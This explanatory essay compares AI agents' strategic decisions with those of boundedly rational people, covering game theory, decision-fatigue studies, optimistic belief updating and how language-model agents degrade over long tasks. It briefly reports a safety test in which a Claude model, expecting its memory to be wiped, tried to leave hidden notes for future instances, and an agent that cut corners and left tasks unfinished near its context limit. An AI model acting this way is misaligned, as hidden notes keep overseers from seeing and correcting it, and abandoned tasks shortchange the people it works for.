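# How AI systems' decisions differ from those of boundedly rational people, and what follows for strategic interaction

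## Rational choice, human limits and how an AI agent decides

In a strategic interaction, such as a wage negotiation, a price war, an auction or ceasefire talks, each party's result depends partly on what the others choose. Anyone predicting the outcome has to assume something about how the parties decide. Economists first assumed that parties never miscalculate. Later they also built models of people as boundedly rational, meaning that they choose sensibly within limits of information, attention, time and computation, and so depart from the textbook optimum. A newer kind of party is the AI agent, a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a goal, so that it takes many actions in a row. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask how far economists' models of humans predict the behaviour of such agents. They argue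 that even slight differences between people and AI agents can grow once many parties are reacting to one another.

### The textbook agent

The ideal agent of economics knows its options and their possible outcomes, and can do any calculation needed to find the best option. It ranks options by expected utility, the sum of the values it puts on the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If the agent values money at its face amount, the gamble is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the sum falls to zero, so the agent prefers the even gamble. But utility need not equal money. Someone who dreads the loss enough to value it at −25 would rationally turn down even the better gamble.

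The agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a buyer puts the odds that a seller has another offer at 1 to 3, a probability of 25 percent, and the seller then refuses to lower the price. If sellers with another offer refuse 80 percent of the time and sellers without one refuse 20 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4, the new odds are 4 to 3, and the probability rises to about 57 percent. If the seller had lowered the price, the ratio would have been one quarter and the probability would have dropped to about 8 percent. The two responses are equally informative, since one multiplies the odds by four and the other divides them by four. News asymmetry is a departure from this symmetry,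 the tendency to move one's beliefs more for good news than for equally informative bad news, or the reverse.

When other people's choices matter too, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Suppose two bakers must decide at the same moment whether to open in a town that can support only one bakery. A baker who opens alone earns 10, each loses 5 if both open, and staying out earns nothing. The first baker opening and the second staying out is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. But two rational bakers who each expect the other to stay out will both open and lose money. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, separate two requirements for equilibrium. Players must respond rationally to their beliefs, and those beliefs must match what the others do, which rationality alone does not ensure.

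### The boundedly rational person

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that people perform the textbook calculations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a definition of rational choice that starts from the information and computing capacity people have. His main illustration is a man selling a house who considers any price of $15,000 or more acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and he takes the first that meets his minimum, though he may miss a better one later. He raises the minimum if acceptable offers come easily and lowers it if they are scarce.

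Simon also calculated that the textbook agent in the same position would set its lowest acceptable price each day equal to what it could expect to get by waiting and selling later. To do this, it would need the probability of every possible offer on every remaining day. A real seller starts high and adjusts as offers come in, without calculating probabilities. Simon tried a similar shortcut on two middle-game chess positions, where eight moves by each side allow roughly 10²⁴ sequences, and found that he needed to examine fewer than 100.

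Some of these departures from the standard theory are sensible even by its own standards. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires that person to compute the digit first, even when the computing costs more than the prize. Other limits look less like sensible ways to save effort. Decision fatigue, a decline in the effort or quality of a person's decisions after many earlier ones, would get worse as the day goes on.

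In games, people are also limited in how many layers of "what do they think I will do" they work through. Economists study this limit with the beauty contest, a game named after a newspaper competition that John Maynard Keynes compared to the stock market. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average cannot exceed about 67, so no one has reason to guess higher. If everyone sees this, the target cannot exceed about 44, and if everyone sees that, it cannot exceed about 30. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the game's only Nash equilibrium.

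Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the contest in a classroom with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. She proposed that people instead reason upward from a naive starting point, a process called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not reason strategically and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players by guessing two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players by guessing 22, a level-3 player guesses 15, and in general a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

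In the two-thirds version, 67 people played and their first guesses averaged 36.73. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or higher. Nobody chose 0, the equilibrium. The best guess against this group was about 25, so a player who chose 0 would have lost to one who stopped after two steps of reasoning and guessed 22. In later comparisons with AI systems, a guess nearer to 0 therefore shows more steps of reasoning, or more confidence in other people's reasoning, but not necessarily better play.

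Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each. The averages fell every round, to between 3 and 17 by the last. Nagel found little sign that people were thinking more deeply. The most common choice stayed about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average, so guesses fell as that average fell. She prefers to explain this as simple learning. Players who had not gone far enough below the previous average went further below it the next time, and those who had gone too far stayed closer to it. Around 73 percent of the adjustments she examined fitted this pattern.

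Camerer and colleagues changed one assumption, so that a player who thinks k steps ahead expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower steps, in roughly their true proportions, instead of all being exactly one step behind. If people take 1.5 steps on average, a two-step thinker expects 40 percent of the lower-step players to guess around 50 and 60 percent to guess 33, which makes the best guess 27 instead of 22. An average of about 1.5 steps fits results from nearly 100 games. The model also explains why equilibrium theory fails badly on first guesses in the beauty contest but does very well in larger versions of the bakery problem, where the number of firms entering a market is close to what demand can support even on the first try. Camerer and colleagues leave open why a person stops at a particular step. Some people cannot reason further, and others assume that their rivals will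 not.

Level-k players respond perfectly to mistaken beliefs. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the other leading model, quantal response equilibrium, in which players hold correct beliefs about one another but make errors in responding to them. The more payoff an error loses, the rarer it is. In the usual "logit" form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), where λ measures precision. If λ = 1 and payoffs are in euros, a player picks an option that is €1 worse than the best about 37 percent as often as the best one, and an option that is €5 worse less than 1 percent as often. Choice is random at λ = 0, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium as λ grows.

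Quantal response equilibrium fits laboratory data well, but a good fit can be weak evidence for the model. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that, without further assumptions about the errors, the model can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any simultaneous-choice game. The fit is therefore informative only if the analyst specifies the form of the errors beforehand.

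### The AI agent

A language model consists of numerical parameters, or weights; Hadfield and Koh put their number in the hundreds of billions. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. One common method trains the model toward outputs that human evaluators would score highly, and another toward outputs that fit a written list of principles. Habits from this stage, such as agreeableness, can appear later in a price negotiation that nobody considered during training.

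The weights of a released model version normally stay fixed while it works. The context, which is the text the model has before it when it produces its next output, changes from step to step. For example, a purchasing agent might act for a firm, its principal, that wants 1,000 valves for less than €12 each. The context opens with the developer's standing instructions and the firm's request. The model outputs a command to search a supplier's catalogue. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model then uses the longer text to write an email offering €9 per valve. The software adds the supplier's reply to the context, and the loop continues until the model indicates that the task is finished or the software stops it. Each decision continues from everything in the context, including the agent's own earlier steps and mistakes.

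An AI agent keeps nothing from one run to the next unless its software saves it. Many agents therefore write notes to files they can read later. Unlike a person's memory, these notes are open to anyone with access to inspect, edit or delete. An agent may also have its own reasons to write things down. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 safety test in which one of Anthropic's Claude models expected its memory to be wiped and tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself.

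Chance enters when the model picks its words. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws a token with probability proportional to exp(score ÷ temperature). At a temperature of 1, a token that scores one point above another is 2.7 times as likely. At 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and near zero the top-scoring token wins almost every time. This is the logit formula again, with one over the temperature in place of λ, but the scores measure how well a token continues the text, not what it pays off. Offers of €9.50 and €95.0, for example, differ only in the position of the decimal point, though one is ten times the other. The sampling rule therefore does not guarantee that an AI agent makes mistakes with large losses less often than mistakes with small ones. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

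Developers build AI agents by optimisation, and several experiments have found language models choosing as if they maximised expected utility. Hadfield and Koh nevertheless argue against treating an AI agent as the rational agent of economics textbooks. They compare the developer's problem to writing a contract. No contract covers every case, and no training signal specifies everything the developer wants, so an agent may be optimising something other than the goal in its instructions. They also point to weak results on tests of economic reasoning, but the best model in the strategic tests they cite was GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, which is a poor guide to current systems.

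AI agents also have limits in Simon's sense, but they differ from people's. The independent researcher Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that computing budget and context length limit how many steps ahead a reasoning model can think, as attention and working memory limit a person. He adds that a model may skip the reasoning in famous games because its training data already contains the solution, in textbooks and lecture notes. If so, a guess of 0 in the beauty contest could come from recall and would be weak evidence of how the same model handles an unfamiliar negotiation. This proposal is not an established finding, but it is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar games.

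### What counts as a difference

When people and AI agents play the same game with the same information and payoffs, their behaviour can differ in its average, its spread, or how it changes over time. Even if the averages match, the spread and the change over time may still differ.

Suppose that half of a large crowd guesses 22 in the beauty contest and the other half guesses 50, while in a separate contest every player is a copy of the same AI model and guesses 36. Both groups average 36, so the target, two-thirds of the average, is 24 in both contests. A newcomer who joins the human crowd has to guess between 22 and 26 to win, because half of the rivals are only 2 away from the target. Against the copies, any guess between 12 and 36 wins, so that contest is far easier even though the average is the same.

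Raising the temperature would spread out the copies' guesses, perhaps as widely as the human ones, but for a different reason. People's guesses vary largely because people differ, and someone who stops after one step of reasoning today will probably stop early tomorrow. Copies of a model with the same context differ only through random sampling. Teo (2026) makes the same point in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft that covers a single model family: a higher temperature widens one cluster of choices and does not produce a mix of reasoning levels. An opponent who studies one copy's past play can therefore use what they learn against all the copies, whereas studying one person helps mostly against that person.

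Copies of a model can also share mistakes. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what those people want. Market prices still reflect what people want if each shopper is small relative to the market and the errors are independent and average out to zero. If many agents make the same error because they run on the same model, their errors are not independent, even if each agent's error is small.

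Groups of people and AI agents may guess alike in the first round and diverge later. Nagel's players lowered their guesses each round after seeing the results. An AI agent with fixed weights can respond to results only if they reach its context. If the software starts every round with a fresh context and no record of earlier rounds, the agent will produce the same distribution of guesses in round four as in round one. If the software includes earlier results, the guesses may fall as people's do, or faster, or hardly at all. A one-round experiment cannot distinguish these cases, and which one occurs depends partly on the software around the model.

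## Decision fatigue and uneven reactions to news in people

Researchers have disputed for more than a decade whether people make worse decisions the longer they have been deciding, and whether they give more weight to good news than to bad. The evidence supports narrower claims. Comparisons of people with AI systems often assume both traits, but an AI agent without them differs from people only to the extent that people have them.

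### What counts as decision fatigue

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, attribute decision fatigue to the mental burden that builds up over many effortful decisions. Several other states look much the same to an observer but have different causes. Someone who slept badly is sleepy at the first decision of the day. A bored person puts in less effort because the work is monotonous, and may recover when an interesting case turns up. A guard who stares at a monitor for hours and misses an intruder has had a lapse of vigilance, which can happen without any earlier decisions.

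In *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, Choudhury and Saravanan (2026) trace the idea of decision fatigue to ego depletion, the theory that all self-control draws on one limited mental resource. According to this theory, people who have just resisted a temptation will put less effort into an unrelated puzzle. The review also notes that several preregistered tests, in which researchers fixed their method in advance, failed to reproduce this effect, and that newer accounts refer to shifts in motivation and attention instead of a depleted resource. People could therefore suffer from decision fatigue even if no such resource exists. One of the review's examples is a study of German car buyers customising an Audi, who became more likely to accept the default options after a long series of choices.

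*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of rational inattention to explain how this could happen to a boundedly rational person. In this theory, a person weighs the benefit of more information against the mental effort of getting it. Tiredness increases that effort, so a tired person asks fewer questions and relies more on what is usually right. In the model's standard form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to how often the person chooses it overall, multiplied by exp(its value ÷ the mental effort per unit of information).

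Suppose a nurse sends 80 percent of callers with a certain complaint to a clinic and tells the other 20 percent to stay at home. For today's caller, staying at home is the better advice by 3 units of value. If the cost of information is 1, the nurse gives the better advice 83 percent of the time. If tiredness doubles the cost and the nurse's overall habits stay the same, the figure drops to 53 percent. The theory predicts that people drift toward their personal defaults as they tire, which researchers can look for in records of real decisions.

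### The Israeli parole boards

The best-known evidence of decision fatigue comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), an analysis of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Eight judges made the rulings on 50 days within a ten-month period, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. The share of rulings that favoured the prisoner fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65 percent after the break. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down, and that they then take the easy course of leaving the prisoner where he is.

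In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) converted the drop into a standardised difference, d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The result was 1.96, more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. With a gap of that size, a random draw from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 92 percent of the time. Few influences on human judgement are nearly as strong, which is a reason to look for another explanation.

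The order of the cases is one possible explanation. For *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), Weinshall-Margel and Shapard collected 227 further decisions from 12 hearing days and interviewed participants, including a panel judge and three attorneys. They concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and boards grant them parole less often. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they controlled for legal representation. But Glöckner points out that they did not report whether the trend was still as steep, and that controlling for rough categories, such as the severity of an offence, may remove only part of a factor's influence.

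Glöckner's own explanation is time planning. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated a judge who makes no errors, never tires and hears cases in random order, but does not start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, 12 percent of favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46 percent of unfavourable ones. Since 36 percent of all cases end favourably, only about 13 percent of the cases that fit would end favourably, even though the judge's way of deciding has not changed. The postponed case then opens the next session, which raises the favourable share after the break above its average. The simulated curve of favourable rulings had roughly the same shape and size as the real one.

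This explanation requires someone to guess how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say that judges do not know its details in advance. When Glöckner simulated judges without this foresight, who stopped only after a case had run over, the pattern disappeared. It came back when he also dropped the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done to avoid small samples, and let neighbouring rulings resemble each other slightly. A simulation can show that scheduling can produce such a drop, but not how much of the real drop it produced. Fatigue may account for some of it, but the fall from 65 percent to nearly zero cannot be used to estimate how much fatigue changes a decision.

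Later court studies have had mixed results. Andersson and colleagues mention an unpublished replication with a weaker effect, and published work for and against the effect. Choudhury and Saravanan include a study of 39,157 cases in which the time of arraignment had small and inconsistent effects on bail and release. The parole study nevertheless became a standard argument for automated decision aids in law, on the reasoning that machines do not get hungry. Chatziathanasiou argues in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that the effect is too doubtful to justify this use.

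### Laboratories, nurses and analysts

If ego depletion explained the parole rulings, it should also appear under controlled conditions. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same preregistered depletion experiment with 2,142 participants. Glöckner gives the combined effect as d = 0.04, not significantly different from zero. With an effect that small, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group about 51 percent of the time. Glöckner acknowledges that a day of real work may exhaust people more than a laboratory task does. The replication is therefore strong evidence against ego depletion as the mechanism, but weaker evidence against fatigue at work.

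Andersson and colleagues tested fatigue directly in nurses working on Sweden's national medical advice line. The nurses rate how soon each patient needs to be seen, on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". A nurse handles about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours. The researchers developed their method on 203,100 earlier judgements and then submitted it as a registered report, a format in which a journal accepts the plan before the researchers have seen the data. The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

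The main tests used much smaller subsets of these data, chosen so that tired and fresh nurses faced the same conditions. The first test used 9,648 calls from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap and both groups take calls from the same queue in near-random order. By then, the morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and handled 4. The second test started from 4,940 calls and compared those before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, where a nurse took at least five calls with little rest between them on each side of the break. Since both tests compare the same work at nearly the same time of day, boredom and sleepiness are unlikely to explain a difference or to hide one.

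Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own most common rating for that type of call, and that they would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a patient to be seen is safe and avoids further questions. Neither effect was notable. Late in a shift, the odds of choosing the most common rating were 7 percent higher, with a 95 percent interval from 6 percent lower to 20 percent higher. Urgency ratings were higher by d = 0.05, with an interval from about zero to 0.10. Before breaks, both measures were slightly lower, contrary to the prediction.

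The researchers summarised the evidence with Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for whole hypotheses. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as they were under the predicted effect. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the analyst considered possible beforehand, and the model here gave most of its weight to effects on urgency larger than the entire rating scale. With such a model, data showing a small effect fit the no-effect hypothesis better. If the expected size is instead about d = 0.2, which the study was designed to detect, the published estimate and standard error for urgency in the shift comparison give a Bayes factor close to 1, which favours neither hypothesis. The break comparison is still clear evidence against an effect.

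The intervals are a better guide. They exclude an effect of 0.2 but not one of 0.05. Andersson and colleagues chose 0.2 as half the effect found in an earlier study at an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40 to 20 percent over a half-day. The study is also limited because nobody measured how tired the nurses felt, the researchers had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, and the nurses used decision-support software that may have kept their judgements steady.

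In the same data, a researcher who looked only at the time of day could easily mistake a difference between callers for tired nurses becoming more cautious. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3 percent at six in the evening and 21.1 percent at midnight. The people who call at midnight differ from those who call at eight in the morning, and the pattern all but disappeared when tired and fresh nurses took calls from the same queue at the same hour.

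Maier and colleagues reviewed 82 publications on health professionals, 72 of them quantitative, and found that 45 percent of the quantitative tests reported significant decision fatigue, in diagnosis, test ordering, prescribing and treatment. If fatigue had no effect and each researcher had run one planned test, only about 5 percent of the results would be significant, so chance alone cannot explain the 45 percent. Confounding by time of day could explain part of it, and so could researchers' freedom to choose what counts as fatigue, since both doing more and doing less can qualify. Andersson and colleagues cite work that attributes more antibiotic prescriptions later in the day to decision fatigue, while Choudhury and Saravanan include a study that attributes fewer prostate cancer tests to it. Maier and colleagues conclude that researchers have defined decision fatigue inconsistently and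 measured it inadequately.

Unlike the nurses' ratings, stock analysts' earnings forecasts can be checked against what happened, so it is clear what counts as a worse decision. Choudhury and Saravanan summarise a study of 605,835 such forecasts. The more forecasts an analyst had issued that day, the less accurate the next ones were, and the more the analyst relied on shortcuts such as rounding. However, analysts also tended to forecast the important firms earlier in the day, perhaps because they expected to tire. Late forecasts therefore tended to cover less important firms, and some of the lost accuracy may come from analysts paying those firms less attention.

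For trained people doing familiar work with breaks, the best-controlled evidence is compatible with little or no change in judgement over a working day, so a collapse in judgement is a poor baseline. Differences between people are easier to see. Among the Swedish nurses, the share of calls rated most urgent ranged from 11.5 percent at the lower quartile to 19.5 percent at the upper, though differing schedules account for part of this. None of these studies covers negotiators who have been awake for thirty hours. An analyst who expects such people to decide badly should rely on research into sleep loss, not on the number of decisions they have made.

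### Giving good and bad news different weights

News asymmetry is easiest to define on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where Bayes' rule becomes an addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + w × log(likelihood ratio)

The weight w equals a when the news is good and b when it is bad. A Bayesian has a = b = 1. The asymmetry is the difference between a and b, so a person whose a and b are equal but below 1 underreacts to good and bad news to the same degree.

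Suppose someone thinks a hoped-for contract has a 50 percent chance, then receives one good and one bad signal, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. A Bayesian would still put the chance at 50 percent. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the good signal doubles the odds but the bad one divides them by only √2, which leaves odds of about 1.41 to 1, or a probability of about 59 percent. After ten good and ten bad signals, this person is about 97 percent confident of getting the contract, even though the evidence favours neither side.

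Other habits can produce the same 59 percent. One is a standing tilt, which is optimism or pessimism before any evidence arrives. Someone who starts at 59 percent and weighs all news equally will still be at 59 percent after one signal of each kind, and after ten of each. Another is confirmation bias, which is resistance to evidence against one's present view, whether or not that view is pleasant. If a person at 50 percent halves the weight of whatever contradicts their current leaning, they end at 59 percent when the good signal comes first and at 41 percent when the bad one does. Under news asymmetry, the order makes no difference. The two biases also differ in how a convinced pessimist treats more bad news. Because the news confirms their view, they would give it full weight under confirmation bias but discount it under news asymmetry.

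Negativity bias in attention concerns which signals a person notices or dwells on. A person with this bias may give more weight to either good or bad news when updating an estimate. For example, someone can read every alarming headline first and still change their estimate less in response to those headlines than to cheerful ones.

### Evidence about oneself, and the charge of artefact

Economists have found uneven updating mainly when the news is about the person receiving it. Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, cites Eil and Rao (2011), on people's beliefs about their own intelligence and attractiveness, and Möbius and colleagues (2022), on people's beliefs about their own ability. In both studies people came to think too well of themselves. The researchers could calculate the strength of the signals they used, so they could compare people's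 reactions directly with Bayes' rule.

Psychologists mostly study uneven reactions to news with a task that Sharot and colleagues introduced in 2011. A participant estimates their chance of suffering some misfortune, such as cancer or car theft, learns how common it is among similar people, and then estimates again. Researchers compare how much people change their estimates after learning that the risk is lower than they thought with how much they change them after learning that it is higher.

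Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, ran a version of the experiment with 80 misfortunes and 27 participants. They secretly adjusted the reported frequencies so that good and bad surprises would be about equally large. Participants changed their estimates by 7.5 percentage points after good news and 6.5 after bad. Under Bayes' rule, applied to each person's own answers, the changes would have been 11.0 and 12.0 points. Participants made about 68 percent of the required change for good news and 54 percent for bad. A Bayesian model with an optimism parameter fitted these data better than one without. The changes after good and bad news differed by roughly one percentage point per piece of news, much less than the amount by which people underreacted to either kind.

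Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that the effect is a statistical artefact. Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, defending their own finding, since Sharot helped create the task. Part of the dispute is about what counts as good news. Suppose a woman thinks that 40 percent of people like her will be robbed at some point but puts her own risk at 10 percent because she is careful. She then learns that the true figure is 30 percent. This is good news for her, and Bayes' rule would lower her own estimate to about 7 percent. But because 30 is higher than 10, a researcher who compares the figure with her own risk will record it as bad news and her lower estimate as a change in the wrong direction. Garrett and Sharot reply that this affects few trials, and that the asymmetry remains when researchers also ask people to estimate the average risk and sort the trials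 by that answer. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux sorted their trials this way.

Shah and colleagues also simulated perfect Bayesians and obtained the same apparent optimism. Nearly all their simulated people thought themselves safer than average, which the model represents as a personal likelihood ratio below 1. Garrett and Sharot object that real participants' ratios averaged 1.12 in their own data and about 1.55 in Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's. But averages of ratios are misleading, because ratios of one quarter and 4 are proportionally the same distance from 1, yet average more than 2. In Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's data, people rated themselves safer than average in 56 percent of trials despite the high average ratio. A stronger reply to Shah and colleagues is to calculate the Bayesian answer for each trial and compare people's answers with it. Garrett and Sharot did this with 32 participants and found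 that people still departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good news.

The argument about pleasant events is harder to settle. If people favour good news, they should revise their estimates more when they learn that a misfortune is less likely than they thought, or that a pleasant event is more likely. Shah and colleagues found this pattern for misfortunes and the reverse for pleasant events, as though people revised more when the figure they were given was lower than their guess. Garrett and Sharot attribute this to the choice of events, most of which were uncommon. If an event happens to 30 percent of people and someone guesses at random between 0 and 100, guesses that are too high miss by 35 points on average and guesses that are too low miss by 15, so downward corrections are larger for purely arithmetical reasons.

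To demonstrate this, Garrett and Sharot simulated people who picked a first estimate at random and then moved a random part of the way to the true figure. With the event frequencies that Shah and colleagues had used, all 1,000 simulated experiments showed a significant bias, optimistic for misfortunes and pessimistic for pleasant events. With frequencies balanced around the middle of the scale, 5 percent did, the rate expected by chance. Garrett and Sharot then ran a new experiment on everyday events in the coming month, with balanced frequencies, and found optimistic updating for both misfortunes and pleasant events. However, the same statistical artifact can also create apparent optimism in any study of rare misfortunes that does not control for the size of people's errors.

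Burton and colleagues (2022) reported that people also revise their estimates more after hearing "less likely than you thought" when the event is neutral, which would mean that the direction of the number matters and not its pleasantness. In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) reanalysed the four experiments and concluded that they contain no such bias, but the results in their table are more mixed. On three of the four measures, the effect is significant only in the first experiment, though the pooled results are close to significance, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.07. On the remaining measure, the effect is significant in the pooled data and in three of the four experiments, though only barely in two of them. Garrett and Sharot also ran their own experiment, with 100 people and neutral events such as buying laundry detergent, and found no asymmetry.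 They had not preregistered it, and a sample of that size could miss a small effect.

Some published effects are probably partly an artefact of the arithmetic both sides have described, but a modest asymmetry remains in studies that control for it. Researchers who use the task also commonly exclude people with signs of depression, as Garrett and Sharot did with 73 of 300 respondents when they built their list of everyday events, so the typical result describes a selected group rather than everyone who might take part in a negotiation.

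### News about the world and about money

Good news about oneself is both pleasant and flattering. To find out whether pleasantness alone makes people trust news more, Thaler ran experiments with more than 1,500 people. Each person first answered a question, such as what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years, with a best guess that seemed equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from one of two sources, picked at random, one always truthful and the other always false, and they had to judge which source had sent it. Because both directions seemed equally likely, the message carried no information about its source (the likelihood ratio was 1), so anyone who trusted it more because it was welcome was letting desire affect their judgment.

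People showed no clear bias toward believing good news on subjects such as survival rates, poverty and infant mortality. They rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7. The same method did detect bias on other subjects. People rated news that suited their political party 5.3 points more likely to be true, and news that they had done better than expected on a test 8.5 points more likely.

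Strictly, this test does not measure the weights a and b. They multiply the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is zero here because the ratio is 1. Thaler instead models the bias as an imaginary extra signal in favour of what a person wants to believe. He also asked people to revise their original guesses, which comes closer to measuring the weights. People were equally likely to revise their guesses after good and bad news.

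A study of climate risks found a similar result. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025) showed 109 people 20 harmful consequences of climate change along with scientific projections. About 43 percent of participants gave more weight to good news and 48 percent to bad, and the average difference was not significant. The evidence on money is thinner. Thaler cites an experiment by Barron (2020) in which a financial stake in the outcome was not enough to produce the asymmetry, and work by Coutts (2018) that found limited evidence of the bias.

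People's average bias can be near zero even when individuals err in opposite directions. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) had participants estimate the share of red balls in an urn from a series of draws, and fitted separate weights for good and bad news alongside terms for confirmation bias and other errors. Across the group, most of the biases cancelled out, except for base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to prior beliefs. Individuals differed widely, and the most common error was to read too much into a run of identical draws. Once the model allowed for such runs, fewer people appeared to favour good or bad news. Researchers who fit only a and b may therefore mistake a reaction to streaks for optimism.

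"People discount bad news" is thus a usable baseline for beliefs about a person's own ability and future, and Thaler's results suggest something similar for political loyalties. For market prices, other people's welfare or the state of the world, a reasonable starting assumption is that people weigh good and bad news equally (a = b), though individuals may differ in either direction. Even where people do discount bad news, a = 1 and b = 0.5 exaggerates the effect. With those weights, one good and one bad signal move a person from 50 to about 59 percent. Using the shares from Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's experiment, 0.68 and 0.54, as rough stand-ins for a and b gives about 52 percent. Ten signals of each kind would bring that figure to about 73 percent, so a bias too small to notice in a single exchange could still matter in a long dispute over which side is stronger.

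## What happens to an AI system's decisions over a long task

People often expect an AI agent to outlast a human opponent because software does not get tired. Human fatigue is a state of the body, so it follows a person from one task to the next and eases with rest. A language model's weights do not change while it works, and every fresh context starts in the same condition. By this reasoning, nothing can build up, so an agent begins its thousandth negotiation of the day exactly as it began its first.

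The argument is sound for separate runs that pass nothing to one another, but it does not cover a single long run. As the context grows during a run, the same weights can produce worse output because the input is longer or messier. This decline is called within-run degradation, and a fresh context removes it.

### What carries over from one run to the next

The software around the model determines whether every run starts in the same condition. A context has a maximum size, called the context window. When a long task outgrows the window, the software has to drop old text or replace it with a summary. Any mistake or omission in that summary, or in the agent's saved notes, affects every later context that includes that text.

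Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, ran into this problem with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model wrote notes for its own later use without being told to. When the engineers relied on these notes instead of their own summarising software, performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. Fixing this kind of carry-over takes a better summary rather than rest.

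The engineers also noticed what they called "context anxiety". As Sonnet 4.5 approached the apparent end of its context window, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left, because it consistently underestimated the remaining space. Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop this, so the engineers repeated them at the end. When they enabled a window of one million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000, the model behaved normally. The hurrying seems to have depended on how much space appeared to remain rather than on how much work the model had already done, much as people hurry before a deadline even when they are not tired.

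A language model could learn to hurry from human writing, which describes many people rushing to finish. Cognition's engineers instead suspect that training taught the model to track how much text its commands would produce. They noticed that it ran many commands in parallel early in its context window and fewer near the limit. Under either explanation, the model learned the habit in training and the context only triggers it. A later version may not have the habit. The evidence is also informal, since it comes from one company's engineers, who give no counts of how often the model hurried.

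### How performance can fall within a run

A language model uses its context through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the model scores the earlier tokens for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The instructions at the start therefore split this total with all the text that follows them. Suppose the instructions are 200 tokens long and each token gets seven times the weight of an ordinary one. With 800 tokens of other text, the instructions receive 64 percent of the attention. With 20,000, they receive 6.5 percent. A smaller share gives other text more chance to influence the result, but it doesn't necessarily reduce compliance, because a model can learn to score instructions higher in long contexts.

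The model's internal state, the list of numbers from which it computes the next token, also drifts from where it was at the end of the prompt. Some drift is necessary because the text has moved on to something new. Drift does harm when the model slightly misreads the task and later steps build on the misreading. Outright mistakes can do further damage because they become part of the text the model is continuing.

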